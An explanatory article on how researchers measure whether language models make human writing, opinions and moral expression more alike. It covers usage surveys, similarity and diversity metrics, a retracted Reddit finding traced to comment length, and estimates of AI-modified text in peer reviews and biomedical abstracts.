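# Measuring whether AI makes human language, opinions and moral expression more alike

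## How AI enters human writing, and why its influence is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes and edits text on request. Most people use one through a chatbot, a web page or app where they type a request and read the reply. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude followed. Many people now write with the help of the same few models, and researchers are trying to measure the effect on human expression. They estimate how much text the models have changed, check whether people adopt the models' words, and test whether people's styles, arguments, opinions and moral judgments are becoming more alike. This growing likeness is usually called convergence, or homogenization. It differs from a shift, in which a group's average moves but its members may stay as varied as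 before.

An LLM generates text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities come from two stages of training. First, developers train the model on a vast body of books, web pages and other writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Then they tune it to answer requests in ways that people rate highly.

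### How people write with a model

A writer can ask an LLM for a full draft with a one-line instruction, give it notes to expand, or give it a finished draft to polish. Many email programs and phone keyboards also suggest how to continue a sentence without being asked, and the writer can accept the suggestion with a tap. The term "AI-assisted text" covers all of these cases and means text that a person submits as their own after an LLM drafted, edited or suggested part of it.

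For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an LLM to use as they liked. Some of the 55 asked it for ideas and arguments, or had it build on text they had already written. Others wrote a first paragraph and had the model write the rest, asked it to review their essay, or had it write the whole essay. Twenty-eight people took less than 40% of their text from the model, by their own account and by the researchers' check of the transcripts, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. Twelve of the 55 refused to have it write any of the essay. So even in one small experiment, essays written with access to AI ranged from having no generated text to being mostly generated.

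Outside the laboratory, people use AI to edit text more often than to draft it from nothing. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplies. The article takes this as a sign that the tool augments human creativity more than it replaces it. That may be right, but the figure doesn't show how much of the writer's wording and meaning survives the edit. Editing also makes AI's influence harder to measure, because much AI-assisted text mixes human and AI wording in ways that readers can't separate.

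### How many people do it, and how often

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is among the leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents across six countries use standalone chatbots every week, including 49% in the United States. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 4% used them almost constantly. ChatGPT use was more common among adults under 50 (57%) than among those 50 and older (28%).

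Far fewer people regularly write with AI than regularly use chatbots. YouGov found in *Who uses AI to write?* that 17% of Americans used AI to write at least weekly in 2026, up from 12% the previous August. The share who never used AI to write fell from 60% to 51% over the same period.

Estimates of how many Americans write with AI depend a lot on the question asked. If 51% never use AI to write, close to half do so at least occasionally. Yet when the same firm asked 1,082 Americans about particular tasks in April 2026, for YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), only 24% had used AI to draft or proofread something and 20% to write an email. Part of the gap probably exists because some people use AI for emails and others for proofreading, so the overall share is larger than the share for any one task. A question about frequency may also count people who tried it only once. Many people are also opposed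 to using AI for email, and 52% said they would not consider having it write one to someone.

In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a survey of 1,147 US adult citizens, 74% wrote text messages daily and 41% wrote emails daily. If only 17% use AI for writing at least once a week, people presumably still write most everyday messages without asking AI for help. Self-reports may underestimate AI use, however, because someone who accepts a suggested phrase on a phone may not think of it as using AI to write.

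The habit of writing with AI is strongest at work. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 32% of British workers use AI in their jobs. Of that group, 56% use it to edit or check their own text, 46% to write letters or emails, 45% to write text for internal documents, and 29% for external material such as advertisements. That means roughly 15% of all British workers have AI write letters or emails for them. Most users (60%) said AI did "very little" of their job.

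Usage records from ChatGPT fit this pattern. United Nations University reports that writing accounts for about 40% of work-related messages, more than any other use. Across all messages, writing's share fell from 36% to 24%. The number of writing requests would still have grown if total traffic rose by more than half, so the smaller share alone doesn't show that people lost interest. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, also shows writing coming up more often in work messages than in private ones. It covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it probably understates business use.

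### Why models from different companies write alike

Models from different companies appear to change writing in similar ways, which makes a billion users less likely to spread out across many styles than if each model had its own. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The three models' edits moved the essays in the same direction. When the students revised their own drafts, the changes were smaller and went in many directions.

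One likely cause is overlapping training text. The companies gather much of their material from the same public web, so their models learn the same patterns in similar proportions. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' frequent use of certain patterns to the over-representation of some kinds of writing in training. For instance, journalism and academic prose contain many em dashes, and models use them far more than most people do.

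Overlap cannot fully explain LLMs' word choices. A program that only learned to predict text should use a word about as often as its sources do in similar contexts, but LLMs use some words, such as "delve", much more often. The main suspected cause is the second stage of training. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, review research that traces the overuse of both boldface and particular words to training on human ratings. They also cite a finding that people tend to prefer a polished answer with less substance to a rougher answer with more.

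Some arithmetic makes it clear how a mild taste among raters could become a strong habit in a model. In the standard setup, raters see two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers then tune the model toward answers that raters would choose, with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before tuning. Write β for the strength of that penalty. In theory, the best the tuned model can do is this:

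new odds of answer A over answer B = old odds × (raters' odds of choosing A over B)^(1/β)

Suppose raters choose the polished answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the model's original odds of giving the polished answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would now give the polished one about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but in general a weak penalty lets training turn a slight majority preference into near-uniform behavior. If raters at different companies share the same slight preference, their models will drift toward the same style.

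Outsiders have to infer much of this because the companies do not publish their full training text or ratings. Anderson and colleagues also point out a problem with calling the result a defect. If the ratings reflect what some people like, the models' style reflects human taste, though not necessarily that of the people who now write with the models.

### From a model's output to a person's values

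A shared style in the models does not by itself make people more alike. Several steps lie between the two, and researchers have gathered evidence at each of them:

1. The model's output is what an LLM writes in response to a request.
2. The submitted text is what a person sends, publishes or hands in, with or without AI assistance.
3. Unaided words are those a person speaks or writes when no AI is helping. If they include words or ideas picked up from a model, that is uptake.
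4. An expressed opinion is the view a reader would attribute to the writer from the text.
5. A held opinion is the view a person reports or acts on when no AI is helping.
6. Values are a person's lasting standards for judging what is good, right or important. Opinions and words reflect them only in part.

Evidence of AI influence at one link does not establish influence at the next. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to improve a letter against a new bus lane, and the model returns a milder letter that concedes the lane's benefits. She may throw it away, as the 12 refusers in the essay experiment might have done, and then the council never sees the model's output. If she sends it, its vocabulary doesn't show how she talks to her neighbors. The council will think she is only mildly opposed, though she may be as angry as ever. If she does come to support the bus lane, she may have changed her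 mind about its effect on traffic while still caring about the same things as before.

Anderson and colleagues point out that the word "delve" can end up in a published document in two ways. ChatGPT may have generated it and a person passed it along, or a person may have written it after reading a lot of model output. Only the second is a change in how that person uses language. Readers can rarely tell from the text which happened, because they can no longer assume that a human chose the words. Even a recorded lecture may follow a script that a model wrote. Anderson and colleagues therefore studied conversational podcasts, where people speak without a script. Some scholars argue that shared language narrows thought, which would link people's unaided words more closely to their opinions and values, but that argument needs separate evidence.

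The list orders the evidence, but AI can have an effect at a later link without having one at the earlier links. People also consult chatbots without writing anything for others. In Simon's survey, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024, and in the six countries with earlier data 20% had used it for advice. A survey by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that 23% of Americans had used AI to assess an ethical choice. Someone in that group could change a moral opinion without submitting an AI-assisted sentence or picking up a new word. Finding no effect at an early link is therefore weak evidence against an effect at a later one.

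This matters beyond linguistics because people treat words as evidence of values. Social scientists infer what a public cares about from survey answers and online posts, institutions read letters and consultation responses, and AI developers tune their models on human ratings and written feedback. AI influence could mislead all of them in the way the bus-lane letter misleads the council, by changing the record when people's values have not changed. Or it could change the values themselves, in which case the record is accurate but partly reflects the models' tendencies. Collecting text from people who have no AI at hand would guard against the first problem but not the second. Anderson and colleagues argue that if models directly influence how people use language, developers have a stronger reason to align them more carefully, since the preferences built into a model may begin to shape the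 norms of human communication.

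## What convergence is and how it is computed

A researcher who reports that AI is making people more alike may have measured any of four changes: a shift in a group's average, less variation within a group, movement toward the model's output, or a smaller gap between two groups. These changes often happen together, but finding one does not show that the others occurred.

### Four changes in one set of scores

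Suppose six residents, three drivers and three bus riders, rate a planned bus lane from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor). A chatbot is asked for a letter about the lane and writes one that readers would place at 10 on this scale. The table shows the residents' scores at the start and after each kind of change. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean score, so it is zero when everyone gives the same score.

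| | Drivers | Bus riders | Average | Variance, all six | Variance within each group | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Shift | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Loss of spread | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Movement toward the model | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 12.92 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Groups growing closer | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

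In the shift, everyone's support drops by one point, and the residents disagree with one another exactly as much as before.

Spread is how much the members of a group differ from one another, and convergence is a loss of spread. In the example, the drivers come to agree among themselves, and so do the bus riders. The variance within each group falls to zero, but the variance across all six people barely changes because most of it comes from the gap between the groups. A claim of convergence therefore has to specify the group in which spread fell.

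Movement toward the model means that people's texts or opinions become more like the model's. In the example, only the bus riders use the chatbot, and each moves up one point. The residents' average distance from the chatbot's 10 falls from 5 to 4.5, but they differ more from one another than before. So if only some people write with AI, a population can sound more like the model and become more varied. Abdulhai and colleagues found movement toward the model in the essays on self-driving cars. When they mapped the essays by meaning, the AI-edited versions landed in a region that no human-written essay had occupied. They also found the edited essays less diverse, which is a separate result because essays that all move the same distance in the same direction stay as different from one another as before.

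Two groups can also grow closer while each stays as varied as it was, or each can become more uniform while the distance between them barely changes. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) cites research on the US Congress which found that members vote with their party more consistently than they used to, although the parties' positions have shifted little. This is usually called polarization, even though each party has converged. The paper distinguishes nine meanings of polarization and shows that any one can increase while another stays the same or falls.

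### Ways to compute spread

The simplest measure of convergence is the variance of one feature of style, such as sentence length. If three writers average 10, 20 and 30 words per sentence one year and 19, 20 and 21 the next, the overall average stays at 20 while the variance falls from 66.7 to 0.67. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) scores each text for complexity and computes the variance of those scores for each month. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) instead tracks the monthly average of each style feature, which can show a shift in style but not a fall in variance.

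Other measures count the word sequences that texts share. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) gives each essay a homogenization score, its average similarity to every other essay on the same topic. One of the paper's similarity measures, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Its common form divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts. "The new lane will help buses" and "The lane will not help most buses" share a series of five words and have 13 words in total, so they score 10/13, or 0.77, even though they contradict each other.

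Researchers also compute the share of word sequences across a set of texts that are distinct, which falls when writers reuse phrases. It also falls as texts get longer, because longer texts repeat more. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), one set of human-written news articles scored 3.04 out of a possible 4 for variety when cut to their first three sentences, and 2.64 in full.

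Word overlap misses cases where people make the same point in different words, so many researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A program called an encoder computes it, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, though real ones have hundreds of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. When both arrows have length 1, cosine similarity equals their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

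The most common measure of convergence in embeddings is mean pairwise cosine similarity, or H, the average score over all pairs of texts in a group. A higher H means less spread. Comparing every pair is slow, since 100,000 comments form about 5 billion pairs, but there is a shortcut:

H = (s·s − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of texts and s is the sum of their embeddings, each of length 1. The dot product s·s adds up the similarity of every embedding with itself and with every other embedding. An embedding's similarity with itself is 1, so subtracting n removes the self-comparisons and leaves the sum of the n(n − 1) comparisons between different texts.

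If three texts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), their sum s is (1.6, 1.8), so s·s = 2.56 + 3.24 = 5.8, and H = (5.8 − 3) / (3 × 2), or about 0.47. The pairwise cosine similarities are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which also average about 0.47.

For a large group, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding, so anything all the embeddings share raises H, even if it has nothing to do with what people wrote.

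The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, expresses diversity as an effective number of different texts. To compute it, put the similarity of every pair into a table with n rows and n columns, divide every entry by n, and find the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how much of the whole lies along each independent direction. Then:

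Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when all n texts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. For the three embeddings above, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is about 1.9, meaning the three texts are nearly as diverse as two unrelated ones.

Friedman and Dieng point out that average similarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large set of essays splits equally between two unrelated arguments, the average dissimilarity is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with four arguments and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The Vendi score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8.

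*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how different the categories were. Several measures outperformed average pairwise distance, the one researchers use most, on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network built over the embeddings, performed best overall.

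An embedding may also reflect wording when a researcher wants it to reflect content. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested for this before studying programs submitted to coding contests. Burtch combined five ways of solving a problem with five ways of naming variables. The embeddings put programs with the same solution closest together, while a measure based on word sequences put programs with the same variable names closest together. In the contest submissions, only the word-sequence measure showed less spread after ChatGPT's release. A researcher who used that measure alone could have concluded that programmers' ideas were converging.

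### How comment length produced a false finding

In August 2026 Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservative Reddit users wrote more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while progressive users did not. Liu has since withdrawn the finding. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) traces the error, and *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) redoes the original analysis.

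The data are 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics. Liu had computed H for each group and month with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. Among right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, H fell until 2022 and then leveled off. Liu fitted a straight line to the months before December 2022 and extended it. Later months lay 0.0081 above the line, which looked like the effect of AI.

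Over the same years, those users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. With this encoder, longer texts look more alike regardless of their content. The encoder produces numbers for each word or part of a word, and Liu averaged them to get one embedding per comment. Averages over many words vary less than averages over few, just as the average of 100 dice rolls tends to be closer to 3.5 than the average of five. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that such averaging makes embeddings more similar, and *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) had already shown that lengthening a text can change its embedding even when the meaning stays the same. So H fell while comments were getting shorter and leveled off when their length did.

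In one test of this explanation, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The topics and authors stayed the same, yet H rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT. Among encoders trained to compare sentences, BGE showed a rise in H from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet's values stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Choosing a better encoder therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that H is unaffected by length.

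They then ran a length-only placebo, replacing each of the 915,225 comments in a sample with a random comment of about the same length from any group and month. This kept each month's mix of lengths but discarded the topic, politics, date and author. In the real sample, the jump among right-leaning users exceeded that among left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal by 0.0089. In the placebo data, the difference averaged 0.0072, or 81% as much. A simulation that drew every month's comments from one fixed pool and cut them to the lengths observed in that month reproduced 78% of the real difference.

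The corrected measure sorts comments into five bands by length, computes H within each band, and averages the five results. With this correction, the difference between right and left disappears on the full set of 6.06 million comments. Liu also tried more than 2,000 other dates as the supposed turning point. The right–left difference at ChatGPT's release was larger than at about 60% of them, so the date does not stand out.

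This does not prove that nothing changed. Liu calculates that the comparison between right and left could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 3.5 times the normal month-to-month variation before ChatGPT. The series for right-leaning users alone is more informative. On the same scale, its corrected jump is 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48, compared with 0.96 on the original measure. But if the series starts in 2021 instead of 2019, the jump becomes 0.61 for right-leaning users and 0.85 for left-leaning users in the same forum. Something may have changed across r/AskConservatives as a whole, though the data don't show that AI caused it.

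The same error appears on a second platform, where texts grew longer instead of shorter. Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers from eight sites of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. With DeBERTa, H rose by about 1.6 standard deviations on each of two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, after ChatGPT's release. The length-only placebo rose more, by 1.9 and 2.1. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. After Liu and Shu accounted for length, no encoder showed convergence on the technical sites.

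One change on Reddit did survive the correction: the two political camps grew closer. Liu and Shu measure the squared distance between their average embeddings as

D = H(left) + H(right) − 2 × H(between)

where H(between) is the average similarity of a left-leaning user's comment to a right-leaning user's comment. Between 2019 and 2022, D dropped by about seven-eighths in r/AskConservatives (0.0145 to 0.0018) and by about two-thirds in r/AskALiberal (0.0080 to 0.0025). The fall ended before ChatGPT arrived. Right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives became slightly less alike among themselves over the same period, so this is a real case of groups growing closer without converging internally. Liu and Shu did not test why it happened.

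Liu is correcting Liu's own earlier finding and has no obvious motive to exaggerate the error. However, the corrected measures were chosen after it was clear how the original one had failed, so the new results are not tests planned in advance. The paper presents them as descriptions of these forums. The truncation test and the placebo do not depend on that choice, so the evidence that length drove the original result is stronger than the evidence about what happened in the forums.

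### Shared topics and a correction that backfires

Similarity also rises when many people write about the same news, even if each writes in their own way. Liu and Shu estimated how much of each week's similarity came from its dominant topic. The topic alone accounted for 78% of the week-to-week variation in r/AskALiberal and 44% in r/AskConservatives. They then looked at 30 US political events they had chosen in advance. Similarity jumped in the week of an event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. The jump disappeared when they removed the dominant topic. Comments replying to the same post did not become more alike either.

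The largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A study that only compared the years before and after ChatGPT would include that jump in its estimate of AI's effect. Liu and Shu say they have demonstrated this problem but not solved it. Their method removes only the strongest direction in each week's embeddings, which may leave other shared topics in place. The method could also remove real convergence if people come to hold the same view of the main topic.

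Another danger is that centering, a popular correction, can reverse a finding. All embeddings from some encoders share a large common part, so researchers subtract the average embedding from each one and rescale the result to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, in which writers who received an AI-generated idea produced stories that were more alike. The original embeddings reproduced that result with all three encoders, but after centering, all three showed the AI-assisted stories to be less alike than the others.

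The stretching causes the reversal. AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left small remainders, and stretching these magnified small differences. Two almost identical stories might leave remainders of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Stretching these to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. Measuring each story's squared distance from its own group's average, without stretching, recovered the original effect.

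### Why experiments are less exposed than before-and-after series

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign who writes with AI. Everyone usually writes in the same period and on the same set of topics, so news events and changes in forum membership can't explain a difference between the groups. Doshi and Hauser's result held even when Liu and Shu measured it with DeBERTa, the encoder that produced the false Reddit finding.

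Length can still matter in an experiment, because AI may change how much people write. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the others. With length held constant, the effect measured with DeBERTa was smaller and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.06).

The experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) largely avoided this problem because a minimum word count kept essays at similar lengths. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with or without AI suggestions. Average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, and similarity also rose within each country. Cosine similarity has no direction, so these figures don't show who moved toward whom. A further comparison, between people who used AI in one country and people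 who did not in the other, showed that AI moved Indian writers toward Americans' unaided style more than it moved American writers toward Indians' unaided style, though both effects were small.

The statistical tests in that study probably overstate the certainty of its results, because they treat pairs of essays as independent, which makes the sample look much larger than it is. The 53 people who wrote without AI produced essays that form 2,784 pairs, each matching an Indian writer's essay with an American's, and every essay appears in more than 20 pairs.

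Before-and-after studies have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over time. A common method, the interrupted time series, fits an equation to monthly data. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* uses this version:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the measure in month t, and Iₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. Tₜ counts the months since then, and εₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump in November 2022, and β₃ is the change in trend after it. A change in text length, topics or authors can also produce a jump or a change in trend, so the equation alone can't identify AI as the cause. In r/AskConservatives, for example, people who first posted after November 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments.

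Holding the task constant rules out some of these alternative explanations. Burtch, for example, compared programs only within the same contest. It can also help to compare against a series that AI should not have affected. Some researchers build one from a weighted mix of similar series, a method called synthetic control. The statistical test itself can produce too many false positives. In Liu and Shu's simulations with no change in length and no real effect, the result was significant in 10–15% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

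Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure convergence or diversity with embeddings and judged how exposed each was to the length problem. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that followed texts over time at medium risk or higher, and 4 of the 19 that compared texts from a single period. A high rating means the conditions for the error are present, not that the result is wrong. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the 12 studies over time adjusted similarity for length.

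Drawing on this work, a sound study should report:

- **The kind of change.** It should give the average and the spread, and where there are subgroups, the spread within each and the distance between them.
- **Length.** It should give text lengths for every group and period, results within length bands, and a length-only placebo beside the main result.
- **The encoder.** It should give the similarity of random pairs, because a measure that already scores unrelated texts at 0.92 has little room to rise. It should also show whether the result holds with other encoders and, if the researchers centered the embeddings, without centering.
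- **Topic.** It should estimate how much of the change comes from people discussing the same subject.
- **Dates and authors.** A study over time should try several starting points and many false turning points, and should separate newcomers from people who were there throughout.
- **Sensitivity.** It should state the smallest effect it could have detected, so that readers can tell good evidence of no change from a test too weak to find one.

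## How much text has been modified by AI

AI-modified text is text that an LLM changed beyond fixing spelling and grammar. Researchers who study millions of abstracts or webpages can't observe how each one was written, so they estimate the LLM's role from traces in the wording. These traces are a poor guide to who came up with the ideas, though they can show who chose the words.

### Hard cases for the definition

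If a chemist drafts a paper in Korean and has an LLM translate it into English, the paper counts as AI-modified because the model chose every English word, even though the chemist did the research and built the argument. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites a spring 2024 survey of researchers in which 40% of the 1,043 respondents used AI for help with translation.

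If a student asks for an AI draft and then rewrites every sentence, the essay doesn't count as AI-modified because none of the model's wording survives, even though the model supplied the argument. Some writers may remove some of a model's wording without meaning to hide anything. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) suggests that native English speakers may use LLMs as often as other scientists do but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

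The definition of AI-modified text excludes grammar fixes, so an estimator should ignore them. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) tested its estimator by having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in human-written peer reviews. The estimated share of AI-modified text rose too little to distinguish from chance. When an LLM instead expanded bare outlines into full reviews, the estimator counted nearly all of the text as AI-modified. It would therefore treat a review much the same whether the reviewer studied the paper, noted ten criticisms and had ChatGPT turn them into paragraphs, or never read the paper and had ChatGPT write the whole review.

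Institutions often care more about who formed the judgments in a text than about whether an LLM was used to write or edit it. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, banned all LLM use in reviewing in 2025 but allowed reviewers to edit and clarify their reviews with an LLM in 2026. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a shift from asking whether an LLM touched the text to asking whether the ideas came from a person. Most estimators can only detect LLM use, not where the ideas came from.

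### Estimating the mix from word frequencies

Several AI conferences publish the reviews that researchers write of one another's papers. Liang and colleagues estimated how much of this text LLMs had modified, but they did not classify individual reviews.

They started with two sets of reviews whose origin they knew. The human set came from the 2018–2022 rounds of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, before ChatGPT existed. For the AI set, they had an LLM review conference papers using the instructions given to human reviewers. For each adjective t, they computed p(t), the share of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the share of AI sentences that do. Adjectives gave more stable results than verbs, nouns or adverbs.

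These frequencies give the probability of a sentence x if a person wrote it:

P(x) = product of p(t) over the adjectives in x × product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x

Replacing p(t) with q(t) gives Q(x), the probability if an LLM wrote the sentence. If LLMs wrote a share α of all sentences, a randomly drawn sentence has the probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the α that makes the whole set of new reviews most likely, which is the value that maximizes

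L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

With one adjective, α is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences, and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews. The rate in the new reviews is 2 per 1,000 above the human rate, and the AI rate is 20 per 1,000 above it, so α is 2/20, or 10%. With many adjectives, no single α fits them all, so the formula finds the one that fits best overall.

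To check the method, the researchers mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true share for every conference tested. In reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences was 6.5% at CoRL (robotics), 9.1% at NeurIPS, 10.6% at ICLR and 16.9% at EMNLP (language processing). For the previous ICLR round, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, the estimate was 1.6% when the true share was about zero, so one or two percentage points of each figure may be error. Reviews for 15 Nature family journals showed no clear rise.

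The estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. This fits the idea that reviewers use ChatGPT when short of time, though busy reviewers may also differ from others in other ways. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) covers later uses of the method and reports AI-modified text in consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

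### Where the figure of 21% comes from

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a higher figure for the same conference, estimating that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. It is a blog post from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Other work now relies on it. For instance, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses its labels to divide all 75,800 reviews into AI-generated ones and the rest.

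Emi ran Pangram's EditLens detector on every review after a researcher offered a bounty for such an analysis. EditLens sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It rated 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. It rated none of those fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited by AI.

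The control makes it unlikely that people wrote many of the 15,899 reviews without AI. But reviews from 2022 can't show whether EditLens distinguishes LLM-written reviews from human reviews that an LLM heavily polished, because neither kind was common then. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result.

Duarte and colleagues built their detector, Sem-Detect, to make that separation. It has several LLMs review the same paper and checks how closely the claims in the review under test match theirs, on the principle that models tend to raise the same points. It combines these matches with statistics about the wording. For a random sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, the two detectors sorted the reviews as follows:

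| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined by an LLM | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The true labels of the ICLR reviews are unknown, but Sem-Detect's errors on test reviews suggest how to adjust its estimates. It detected only 65% of fully AI-generated reviews when they came from unfamiliar models and prompts. Dividing its 5% estimate by 0.65 gives about 8%, still far below 24%. It also misclassified 35% of human-written reviews as AI-refined. If its error rate was the same on the ICLR reviews, people wrote roughly half of them without AI, instead of the 34% in the table. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that AI had some part in about half of the reviews than the claim that it wrote 21% of them.

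Baumann and colleagues report that ICML's organizers watermarked the PDFs of 2026 submissions to catch LLM use, instead of relying on a detector. They flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a no-LLM rule that the reviewers had accepted. This figure includes only violations that were caught, so it doesn't measure how common LLM use is, but it does show that some reviewers use LLMs even after agreeing not to.

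### Excess vocabulary

The mixture model needs sample AI text, so researchers have to guess which models and prompts people use. Kobak and colleagues avoid this guess by borrowing a method from studies of excess deaths, which compare mortality in a crisis with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, they compared the share that contained each word in 2024 with the share expected from the trend of 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

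Vocabulary also shifts for reasons other than AI. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large shift, but almost all of its excess words were about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, the excess words were almost all stylistic, such as "underscores" and "showcasing". Kobak and colleagues counted 379 of these, two-thirds of them verbs. No new disease or research method would explain why so many scientists suddenly started using them.

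If "potential" appears in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, LLMs presumably processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group gives a higher minimum. The excess was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rare style words and 13.4 points for a separate group of 10 common ones, including "crucial" and "insights". Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. For comparison, the excess for four words about COVID reached 6.9 points in 2021.

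Holzwarth and colleagues derive a tighter bound for the same kind of data. Write q for the share of papers that contain a marker word, and β for the share that someone wrote with an LLM's help. Papers without such help contain the word at the rate p_human, and papers with it at the rate p_LLM. Then:

q = (1 − β)p_human + β·p_LLM

Solving for β gives
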